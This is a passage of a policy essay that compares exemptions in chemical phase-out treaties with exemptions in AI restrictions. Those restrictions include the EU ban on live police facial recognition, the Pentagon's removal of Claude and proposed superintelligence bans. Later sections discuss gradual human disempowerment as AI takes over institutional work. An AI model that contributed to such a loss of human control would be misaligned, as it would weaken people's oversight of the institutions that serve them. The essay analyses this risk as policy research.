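- On rice, chlorpyrifos was a **proven option**, which does not imply that the others fail.

IPEN replies that alternatives exist for every use and that more than 50 countries have banned chlorpyrifos completely or partly. The South African government says it is banned in South Africa. These bans are good evidence that farming can continue without chlorpyrifos, but a partial ban elsewhere does not prove that an Indian farmer has an affordable treatment for every pest on the list. The case for exempting rice looks weakest. Where the case is that alternatives are not registered in India, it looks temporary, since India could register them. An expert review might have separated the strong claims from the weak ones.

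The Parties also banned medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which make plastics flexible and have many industrial uses, but some of the exemptions last much longer than five years. Certain metalworking fluids may contain them until 2036, and some spare parts and ammunition until 2041. Long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids, a group of PFAS, received similar exemptions for parts of vehicles that are no longer in mass production. The life of old equipment determines these dates. A manufacturer can design a new car without these chemicals, but may have little reason to redesign and retest a part for an old one.

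IISD reports that the EU asked countries to stop bypassing the experts, although an observer recalled that the EU had itself sought defence exemptions for the chlorinated paraffins.

The most unusual request concerned UV-328, which protects plastics from sunlight. The Parties had already banned it in 2023, with exemptions for other uses. During the expert review, the airline industry had wrongly said it was switching to alternatives. UV-328 was later found in sealing tape and adhesives in nearly 4,000 aircraft destined for more than 60 countries, and Ethiopia proposed a new exemption. Each aircraft contained 8 or 9 grams, for a total of less than 40 kilograms.

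The Parties agreed, but the exemption covers only use of the chemical and ends in 2030. Countries that rely on it must report each year, and the expert committee will assess their progress. The Parties also strongly urged governments not to reopen other bans in this way. Grounding or refitting thousands of aircraft over a few grams of the chemical in each would have been hard to defend. But the decision rewarded an industry for supplying wrong information, and only the Parties' non-binding appeal discourages others from doing the same.

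### Short exemptions or wider agreement

IPEN wanted no exemptions for the three new listings. Failing that, it wanted each exemption to cover a narrow, clearly defined use and to last no more than five years at first. Industry would have to prove that it could not replace the chemical and to say when it would stop using it. Products would also need labels or some other way to trace the chemical.

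Experience with brominated flame retardants supports the demand for tracing. In 2009 the Parties banned several of them but allowed plastics containing them to be recycled, without requiring anyone to identify those plastics. According to IPEN, developing countries ended up with large stocks of contaminated goods, and the exemption let the chemicals spread through recycled plastic into new products.

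Giulia Carlini, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Krishnamurthy in *New proposal to add exemptions for a banned hazardous chemical under Stockholm* that claims about missing alternatives "often hide a matter of political will and economic interest". She said companies have little reason to develop a safer product while the law lets them sell the old one. The albuterol case supports her argument, since cheap CFC inhalers slowed sales of their replacements. A late exemption also penalises companies that have already paid to switch.

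The usual defence of exemptions is that they make agreement possible. The Stockholm Convention's secretariat says they give countries time to find alternatives or phase out a use. EIA UK (2025), a campaign group, suggests similar flexibility for the proposed plastics treaty, so that countries that are not ready don't get left behind or hold back the rest.

Countries can also stay out of a ban instead of compromising. Down To Earth's *Ominous exemptions* reports that about 20 countries, including India, have declared that a new ban binds them only if they ratify it. Several countries had rejected the UV-328 ban entirely because they were waiting for aircraft. The Rotterdam Convention, which met alongside the Stockholm Convention, is a suggestive comparison because it has no bans to exempt anyone from. It only requires countries to share information about hazardous chemicals and consent to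 imports. Days after agreeing to eliminate chlorpyrifos under the Stockholm Convention, governments failed to agree even to list it under the Rotterdam Convention.

This makes the reply plausible, but it justifies fewer exemptions than governments usually grant. In 2022 the Parties banned PFHxS, another PFAS, without any exemptions, so agreement does not always require them. India can obtain its chlorpyrifos exemptions and still decline to ratify the ban. A country that needs time can usually accept an expiry date, as the HBCD exemptions show. The argument supports having some exemptions more strongly than it supports making them long or skipping the expert review.

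### How much five cases can show

These five cases are well documented partly because their exemptions were large, long or contentious. Phase-outs without exemptions attract less attention, but they are the most important comparison. The parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed no new halon for 1994, which fits the theory about substitutes. The theory would look much weaker if other bans succeeded without exemptions despite poor substitutes, but five cases chosen for their exemptions can't show whether any did.

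The causes are also hard to separate because they changed together. As CFC-free inhalers reached the market, the Parties tightened the rules, companies changed sides and the supply of CFCs shrank. Any one of these might have ended the exemption on its own a few years later. Governments may also set short deadlines because they already expect a use to end soon, so the deadline may not be what ends it. DDT has no end date partly because African governments expected to go on needing it.

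Comparisons within a case are more reliable because the chemical and most of the available substitutes are the same, though climate, soil and politics still differ. For example, Europe gave up critical uses of methyl bromide eight years before the United States did under the same treaty, and American and Canadian nurseries faced different rules for similar work.

Nobody seems to have published a systematic study of how long exemptions last across treaties and why. The closest is a 2023 count by IPEN, reported in Down To Earth. The Stockholm Convention's Parties listed 18 chemicals or groups for elimination between 2001 and 2011 but only eight between 2012 and 2022, and they granted more exemptions in the second period. This may be a worrying trend, as Down To Earth says, but the increase in exemptions could reflect harder cases as well as weaker resolve. The first chemicals were mostly old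 pesticides and oils that many countries had already abandoned, while the later ones were still in widespread use.

The Stockholm register could support a better study, because it gives dates and reasons for each exemption, and sometimes quantities. A researcher would have to add when each substitute became available, approved and affordable, and check whether use stopped when the exemption ended.

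## Exemptions already written into AI restrictions

AI restrictions are too new to show how long their exemptions will last, but what applicants have to prove can already be compared. The European Union bans live facial recognition by police, with exceptions for serious crimes and emergencies. The US Defense Department ordered the removal of one company's AI models, with exceptions for critical missions that had no alternative. Proposals to ban the most advanced AI mostly define which systems they cover and hardly address particular uses. Only the Defense Department's exception closely resembles the two-part test in Decision IV/25, and it came out of a contract dispute with a supplier.

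### Live facial recognition by European police

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI and prohibits a few practices altogether. One of these is "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, which usually means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. There are three exceptions, all of them narrow according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*:

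- finding missing people and victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a terrorist attack or a specific, imminent threat to someone's life or safety
- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery

The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them, and a country may adopt some or none.

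Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, police must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights and register it in an EU database before using it. They also need permission from a court or an independent authority. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, an explanatory passage of the Act, calls for "express and specific authorisation" of each use. In an emergency, police may start without permission but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data.

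The authority may approve only what is "strictly necessary", with limits on the time, the place and the people police are looking for. It must consider how much harm would follow "if the system were not used" and how using it would affect people's rights, according to the text published by Prighter.

This is a real test of need, applied by someone outside the police, but the test of substitutes is weaker. Live recognition is presumably not strictly necessary where ordinary police work would do, but the Act does not require police to explain why each alternative they tried failed, as applicants for CFC exemptions had to. The Act also sets no limit on how many authorisations a country may grant. Each authorisation is temporary, but the three exceptions have no expiry date. The Commission must review the list of prohibited practices every year, which could in principle lead to narrower exceptions.

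The exceptions were made partly to reach agreement. The European Parliament supported a full ban in June 2023 but gave way in a three-day negotiation that December, according to Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU*.

Police can also legally use facial recognition outside the three exceptions. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the ban covers live identification but not searches of recordings, such as footage from security cameras. These searches count as a high-risk use, which is legal but subject to various duties. A police force that can wait may therefore get much of the same information without an exception. Similar work can face very different rules depending on its legal category, as with American and Canadian strawberry nurseries.

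### National security, older systems and the 2026 delay

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore does not require an intelligence agency to have a listed purpose, an impact assessment or a judge's permission before using live facial recognition, although national law may impose its own conditions. The exclusion exists mainly because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state. Nobody had to show that these uses were necessary or lacked substitutes, because they were outside the restriction from the start, as American aircraft were under the ban on leaded petrol.

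The EU AI Act treats systems already in use differently depending on whether it bans them or only regulates them. Prohibited uses had to stop in February 2025, however old the system. The original Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market by 2 August 2026 from the new duties unless their design later changed significantly. Those intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, but a private company could keep an unchanged system indefinitely. This resembles the Stockholm Convention's exemptions for spare parts, except that those end in a fixed year.

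A 2026 amendment then postponed the duties themselves, which include managing risks, keeping records and providing for human oversight. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before many of the duties were due to start, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. They begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, for AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

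The delay applies to everyone in these categories, including companies that were ready to comply. It probably also increases the number of older systems, because companies have more time to put products on the market before the duties begin.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start once it found that technical standards and other support were ready, or on the two new dates at the latest. The final law instead sets a fixed timeline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This avoids a problem with the Minamata Convention, whose deadline for mercury catalysts depends on a finding that China has been able to block. Legislators can still postpone a fixed date, and they have now done so once.

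The amendment added two prohibitions without relaxing the existing bans. The new prohibitions cover AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. Companies whose AI generates text, images, audio or video also got a grace period until 2 December to meet a transparency rule for systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

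### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The US Defense Department's removal of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is the closest case so far to withdrawing AI from critical work. In February 2026 Claude was the only model available on the military's classified networks, though three rivals were on unclassified ones, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Claude was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that the military uses in planning strikes.

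The dispute was over Anthropic's terms of use for Claude, which the department wanted to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree, threatening otherwise to designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to invoke a law that compels companies to supply products essential to national security. The two threats imply opposite views of whether the military could do without Claude.

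On 27 February President Donald Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Defense Department and similar users six months to do so. Hegseth made the designation on 3 March. In a memo a few days later, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told its organisations to remove the products within 180 days. Contractors also had to stop using them on defence work.

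The memo also allowed exemptions in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Davies would consider them only for "mission-critical activities directly supporting national security operations where no viable alternative exists". Applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risks, and only Davies could grant an exemption, according to CBS News. There appears to be no public record of whether she granted any or how long one would have lasted.

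Many Pentagon users expected replacing Claude to be difficult. Some told reporters in March that it could take 18 months, according to Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026). In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir said that installing a different model was simple, but staff also had to disconnect Claude from other software, and each replacement needed security approval. Some users thought Claude was better than its rivals and delayed removing it, while others prepared to return to it once the dispute ended, according to The Star's *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

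The deadline slipped by about a month. Hegseth's six months would have ended on 27 August, and Davies's first memo moved the date to 2 September. On 2 April she issued a nearly identical memo, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The second memo dropped the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Contractors also had trouble identifying what to remove, since a program bought from one company may rely on Anthropic's model through another.

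Even so, the removal went much faster than the users had predicted. On 1 May the department signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A month later Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude with models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, and that the change had not affected operations (Stan, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*, 2026).

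Neither man is a neutral witness, since Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case for excluding it, and Palantir sells software that lets customers switch between models. Michael added that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But that official blamed the department's unclassified platform, which did not let staff build AI agents or connect the models to their email, so the comparison is not a fair test of the replacements. The claim that nothing suffered is plausible but unproven, because no one has published measurements of the work before and after the switch.

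Some of the department's staff may also have kept using Anthropic's products. The District Court cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company offered for defensive cybersecurity. If the reports are right, the agency was adopting one Anthropic model while the rest of the department was removing another. It is unclear whether the agency had an exemption.

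### What a change of supplier can show

The removal of Claude is weak evidence about whether the military could manage without AI. It was more like a hospital switching brands of CFC inhaler than giving up CFCs. Several large companies already made rival products. The department was not trying to use less AI, and it ended up with more models on its classified networks than before.

The case shows that "no alternative" can mean no approved alternative. In March Michael described the department as dependent on one provider "without another alternative", according to Fortune (2026). The military was already using some alternatives on unclassified systems, but they lacked approval for classified work. The department granted that approval within about two months once it had a strong reason to. An exemption based on the situation in February could have made Claude look irreplaceable for much longer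 than it was. Michael later called reliance on a single model a mistake regardless of the dispute, which seems right, since a supplier can also fail or fall behind.

Courts have disagreed about whether the designation was legal. One of the two laws Hegseth relied on required him to find in writing that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. Under this test the government has to show that it has no alternative to the restriction, whereas an essential-use test requires the user to show that there is no alternative to the product. The District Court found no record of which lesser measures the department had considered. On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

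The other law led to the opposite result. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the litigation was continuing in November. A win for the company would not necessarily lead the department to use Claude again. The District Court noted that the department is free to choose its own AI supplier, whether or not the wider ban is legal.

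### Proposals to ban the most advanced AI

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It has not become law. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. People who broke it could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

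Sanders and Casar's bill would ban AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would also ban any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary lists no exceptions for medicine, defence, research or anything else. A narrow system, such as one that only reads X-rays, would seem to remain legal because it falls outside the definition, so its owner would not have to show that anyone needs it.

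The main dispute is over how broad the definition is. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. That criticism has some force because the sponsors' definition includes AI that only matches people, although MeriTalk describes the ban as covering AI that surpasses human intelligence. Current general-purpose models arguably match people already across a wide range of office work, programming and mathematics. If a court agreed, the law would ban products that many people use every day, with no procedure for keeping the important uses.

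Sanders and Casar say they want to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A definition based on control or on particular dangerous abilities would fit that aim better than one based on general competence, though it might be harder to test. In November Casar called for a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

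The pause has no end date either. It lasts until the new agency is ready, so a delay would prolong the restriction, whereas under the rule on mercury catalysts a delay prolongs the restricted activity. AI companies would therefore have good reason to want the agency to work quickly, while opponents of AI might not.

One detailed draft of an international agreement would restrict AI according to the scale of its training. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, published it in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training new models with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, well below what the leading models of 2023 needed. The coalition would also track AI chips to check compliance and stop research that advances towards superintelligence.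 People could keep using current AI applications that are safe.

This approach partly resembles the Montreal Protocol, which limited the production of CFCs but let people use up existing stocks. A stock of CFCs eventually runs out, but people can copy a trained model and run it for as long as they have computers. Existing uses could therefore continue without renewal or proof of need. The limit on training would presumably apply to a large model for a narrow scientific purpose just as it would to a chatbot, while a dangerous model that needed little computation might stay below it. Scher and colleagues also accept that better training methods could weaken the agreement.

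### How these tests compare with the essential-use test

Decision IV/25 allows an exemption only if the use is necessary and no adequate substitute exists, and it limits each exemption to a fixed quantity and period. The AI restrictions already in force omit many of these requirements.

| Restriction | Must users show need? | Must they show a lack of substitutes? | Limit on quantity | Expiry date | Who decides |
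|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on live identification by police | Yes, for a listed purpose | Only as part of strict necessity | None overall | For each authorisation, but not for the exceptions | A court or independent authority |
| EU exclusion of national security | No | No | None | None | Each government |
| EU delay for high-risk systems | No | No | None | December 2027 or August 2028 | EU legislators |
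| Pentagon removal of Claude | Yes, for a critical mission | Yes | None reported | None reported | The chief information officer |

The Pentagon's wording is in some ways stricter than the Montreal test, since "mission-critical" is narrower than "critical for the functioning of society". The required plan for reducing risks resembles the duty to minimise emissions of CFCs. However, the Pentagon's wording doesn't define a "viable" alternative, so a model that is somewhat slower, or that needs six months of security checks, might or might not count. The Montreal test is similarly vague about cost.

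Unlike the Montreal test, the EU's test for police use of live recognition balances harms. Suppose police could find a missing child almost as quickly by searching recorded footage. Under the Montreal test, that alternative could be enough to rule out live recognition. A European judge would also consider how urgent the search was and how many other people the cameras would scan. Balancing harms suits a hazard that varies with each use, but makes it harder to predict whether police will use live recognition less as other methods improve.

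Neither test has an equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's technical committees. A European judge is independent of the police but may know little about the available technology. Davies had technical staff, but she also had to carry out the removal, which gave her a reason to refuse exemptions. Military units that wanted to keep Claude had the opposite incentive, and they knew more than she did about what their work required.

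## What the record predicts for withdrawing AI from critical uses

When the Pentagon removed Claude, it replaced it with other companies' AI. Returning the work to people would be much harder, and no country seems to have tried it on a large scale. Past phase-outs suggest an optimistic forecast, in which governments exempt critical uses, these make up a small share of the total, and the share shrinks as substitutes improve. Governments would almost certainly grant the exemptions, but the exemptions are much less certain to stay small or shrink, because AI differs from a chemical in ways that affect both.

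### Why someone might want a partial rollback

A partial rollback means withdrawing AI from some uses while allowing it in others. One reason to want it is the fear of gradual loss of control, in which people lose influence over institutions as AI systems take over the work and decisions that run them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe this process in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and their argument does not require any AI to rebel or seize power. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these institutions cannot function without human work. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever done without human work.

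A government needs taxpayers, officials who apply laws with some judgement, and soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. If AI supplied the revenue, the administration and the security, the government could ignore its citizens much more easily. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their people. Workers also have influence as customers. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so people who lost their wages would lose much of their power to shape what the economy produces.

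This could happen without anyone intending it. Companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that do not, and companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence politics and culture. In the milder case, people grow richer but have less and less say, and in the worst case they can no longer afford necessities.

Some critics doubt that people will lose control of AI by default. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume unhindered technological progress, which is unlikely because technology develops within a wider society. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, mainly because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business. But a deliberate rollback would be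 one way for society to hinder a technology, so someone could accept the first objection and still want a rollback.

A rollback is attractive because institutions would depend on people again. Kulveit and colleagues do not propose one, but they suggest milder limits, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, and expect even these to "serve mostly as stopgaps". The more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and a country that gives up AI may fall behind one that does not. Exempting the most valuable uses would ease both pressures, which is a good reason to prefer a partial rollback to a complete one.

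### Whether one use can be separated from another

Inhalers and refrigerators both contained CFCs, but they were easy to tell apart. A single general-purpose AI model can summarise a patient's records, check a contract and help plan a military operation. A law could permit the first of these tasks and forbid the others, but someone would have to determine which task the model was being used for.

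A model often cannot tell what a request will be used for. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a criminal who uses AI to trick an employee into revealing a password. The criminal may ask it to collect public information about the employee and then to write a persuasive email. Each request is innocent by itself, and a marketing department might make the same ones. They conclude that companies should not rely on models to prevent misuse. The same difficulty would arise if the law allowed a model only for essential purposes.

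Users may also resist the attempt. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that in February a senior US official called it unworkable for the Pentagon to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic and saw a large grey area around the company's two restrictions. The official was not impartial, since the Pentagon wanted no restrictions at all. Still, those two restrictions had already caused months of argument, and a national rollback would need rules for thousands of tasks.

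Organisations and pieces of software are easier to separate than individual tasks. Disconnecting Claude from the Pentagon's other software was laborious, but it shows that a large organisation has places where an inspector could look for AI. Vincent describes how the Pentagon also uses different suppliers, security levels and deployment methods for its classified and unclassified systems. A government could therefore license a hospital's image-reading software, or give an office a chatbot that cannot send emails or act on its own. It would struggle to restrict the office to using the chatbot for one kind of memo but not another. Everyone in the office would tend to get whatever AI the most demanding permitted use required, as with leaded fuel at an airport with one tank.

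Narayanan and Kapoor raise a broader enforcement problem in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. Models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that any attempt to keep advanced AI out of circulation will erode and that governments will respond with ever stricter controls.

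That is a strong objection to a policy meant to keep dangerous abilities from every criminal and hostile state. It is less serious for a rollback meant to preserve human influence, because such a rollback could tolerate a lot of private cheating. Its main targets would be banks, ministries and large employers, whose AI use would leave contracts and payments as evidence and might be reported by staff. The hardest cases would be companies whose foreign competitors still used AI freely.

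### Whether harm falls in proportion to use

A tonne of a given CFC does about the same damage whether it came from an inhaler or a refrigerator. Regulators could therefore count tonnes, and a 99% cut in emissions meant roughly a 99% cut in new harm. AI's influence over institutions probably does not fall in proportion to the amount of use withdrawn.

Suppose exempt uses make up a share s of all AI work, and each unit of that work carries w times as much influence as a unit of any other. If all the other uses stop, the share of AI's influence that remains is

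R = s × w / (s × w + 1 − s)

If exempt uses are 5% of all AI use and carry no extra influence, 5% of AI's influence remains after the other uses are withdrawn. If each exempt use carries ten times as much influence as any other use, 34% remains, and at 20 times, 51% remains. In that last case, a country could abolish 95% of its AI use and remove only about half of AI's influence. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how much more influence exempt uses carry.

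w is likely to be high in defence and finance. According to CBS News, commanders had to remove Claude from Pentagon systems that included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. If AI replaced the soldiers and police who can now refuse orders, an important check on government would disappear, even if AI replaced no one else. In finance, a few automated systems can move a whole market. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators let automated trading continue but added new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too sharply.

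But ordinary jobs matter too, because if a rollback returned millions of them to people, wages and income taxes would recover and the government would again need a productive population. Exempting defence would leave the army less dependent on people, but it would not undo this gain. If a few exempt AI companies earned enormous profits, though, the government could live on taxes from them, much as a rentier state lives on oil, no matter how many people had returned to work elsewhere.

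Harm may also have thresholds. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people had given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of disempowerment in military systems and for long-term studies that could detect it early. If there is a threshold, a large cut in AI use might achieve little if use stayed above it, while a modest cut might be enough if it brought use below it. Kulveit and colleagues treat where such thresholds lie as an open research question, so nobody can yet set a safe cap on exempt uses.

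An exemption could instead require a person to approve each AI decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person who has to approve everything will either approve decisions without properly checking them or lose out to less careful competitors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' output reflects human values less well. Human approval is probably worth requiring for decisions such as firing a weapon, when there is time for it, but it is not good evidence that people still control the institution.

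Another danger is that governments would write the exemptions and could exempt too many of their own uses. A state that kept AI for surveillance and administration while withdrawing it from companies and citizens would become more powerful relative to both. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about other remedies, arguing that using the state to correct the economy makes people more dependent on the state. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with them about much else, also worry that restrictions on AI concentrate power.

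### Whether substitutes would improve or decay

While the exemption for CFC inhalers lasted, companies developed replacements. The main substitute for AI is often a person who can do the job without it, and that person may get worse at it from lack of practice or retire without a successor. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which people and companies stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. The skill can then become scarce before AI is good enough to replace it.

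The best-known evidence that existing skills decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors' performance is often measured by the share of their examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 retrospective study of four Polish centres by Budzyń and colleagues. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with colonoscopies from the three months after. It covered 1,443 procedures, all performed without AI by 19 experienced doctors. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) that remained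 after adjustment for other factors. But the study was not randomised, and the patients, the season or some other trend may have differed between the two periods.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that correlates with adenoma detection.

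| | Colonoscopies | Before AI | With AI | After exposure, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 1,443 | 28.4% | Not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 3,208 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 1,805 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, but after adjustment they performed no better or worse without it than they had before using it. The experienced doctors' results are more informative about deskilling, because a drop as large as the Polish one would probably have shown up in more than 2,000 examinations without AI. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and three did 25 or fewer.

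The Norwegian study is also closer to a real withdrawal, because its doctors lost the AI altogether. The Polish doctors still had it for other patients and may have paid less attention when it was absent. Together, the studies suggest that experienced doctors may lose some skill, but that this is far from inevitable. Neither study followed doctors for many years or included any who had learned colonoscopy with AI from the start. A shortage of newly trained people seems the greater danger, but there is little direct evidence about it.

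Organisations also change how they work to suit a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity brought factories few gains for decades, until owners rebuilt them around production lines. A rebuilt factory could not easily return to steam. AI will probably be easiest to withdraw before organisations redesign their work around it, when its benefits are also smallest.

Older software, as well as people, can substitute for modern AI. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 kinds of software that predict individuals' behaviour, for purposes such as criminal sentencing and insurance. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old. Where such methods still work well enough, an organisation can stop using a modern AI model without returning to paper files.

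Another difficulty is that AI keeps improving. CFC inhalers did not get better every few months, so their replacements had a fixed standard to meet. If a substitute for AI has to match the latest model, human work may never qualify. Assessors could instead ask whether the substitute does the job as well as people did before AI, or well enough for the service to be safe.

Withdrawing AI too late would also be harder to correct than withdrawing it too early. South Africa recovered from its early withdrawal of DDT partly because it could still buy the old product. A government that withdrew AI too early could restart a stored model, though the model would need new security checks and be somewhat out of date, whereas one that waited until the skilled people had gone would need years to train more. This is a reason to keep people in practice now, even if one doubts that a rollback will ever be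 necessary.

### Who could judge need independently

Like the growers who wanted methyl bromide, AI's users would supply much of the evidence for their own exemption, and they would have created some of their need themselves. One US defence official told Vincent that staff could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. The official reasonably wanted them to learn a new skill, but heavy use in such an office would not show that the work required AI.

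Developers are no better placed to judge. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, it seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Detecting sepsis is essential, but this tool was not, and an exemption for "AI in critical care" would have covered it.

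Regulators may also come to depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI decisions in government could become too complex for people to review without more AI. A regulator that relied on AI for such reviews could be independent of the applicant and still find it hard to imagine working without the technology.

The best test of need is probably to take the AI away for a while and measure what happens. The Norwegian trial shows that this is practical, since each doctor's earlier results served as the comparison. A regulator could ask a sample of hospitals or tax offices to work without AI for a month each year, in random order, and publish the results. That would have exposed exaggerated forecasts like those of some Pentagon users, and it would also keep people in practice at working without AI.

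Such tests have limits. A month without AI would show whether experienced staff can still cope, but not whether they could do so for years. Nobody should switch off a system that patients rely on without a way to restore it quickly. Independent testing would be hardest in defence and intelligence, where secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking the results. Armed forces can hold exercises without AI, but they would be assessing their own performance.

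### Breast screening and the two-part test

AI-supported breast screening is one of the best-documented critical uses. Gommers and colleagues reported a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in *The Lancet* in January 2026. In ordinary screening, two radiologists examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the AI group, software estimated the risk of cancer, and a second radiologist usually examined only the images with the highest scores. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers at screening with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

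The first condition of Decision IV/25 is easy to meet, because finding breast cancer early is necessary for health. The second is harder, because two radiologists are an obvious alternative to AI. They did this work before AI and still do in many places. They detect fewer cancers, but under the European Commission's criteria a substitute may perform somewhat worse than the original. An applicant could avoid the conclusion that two radiologists are an acceptable substitute by describing the use as "detecting at least 80% of cancers", which would make AI irreplaceable by definition.

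It is uncertain how much worse screening without AI is for patients. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. Combining the figures gives a rough comparison. For every 100 such cancers in the ordinary group, radiologists had found about 282 at screening. In an AI group of the same size, about 88 cancers appeared between screenings and radiologists found about 363 at screening. Radiologists with AI therefore found about 81 more cancers at screening, while only about 12 fewer appeared later. Some of the other 69 would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Earlier detection may still save lives, but the gain is smaller than the headline percentages suggest.

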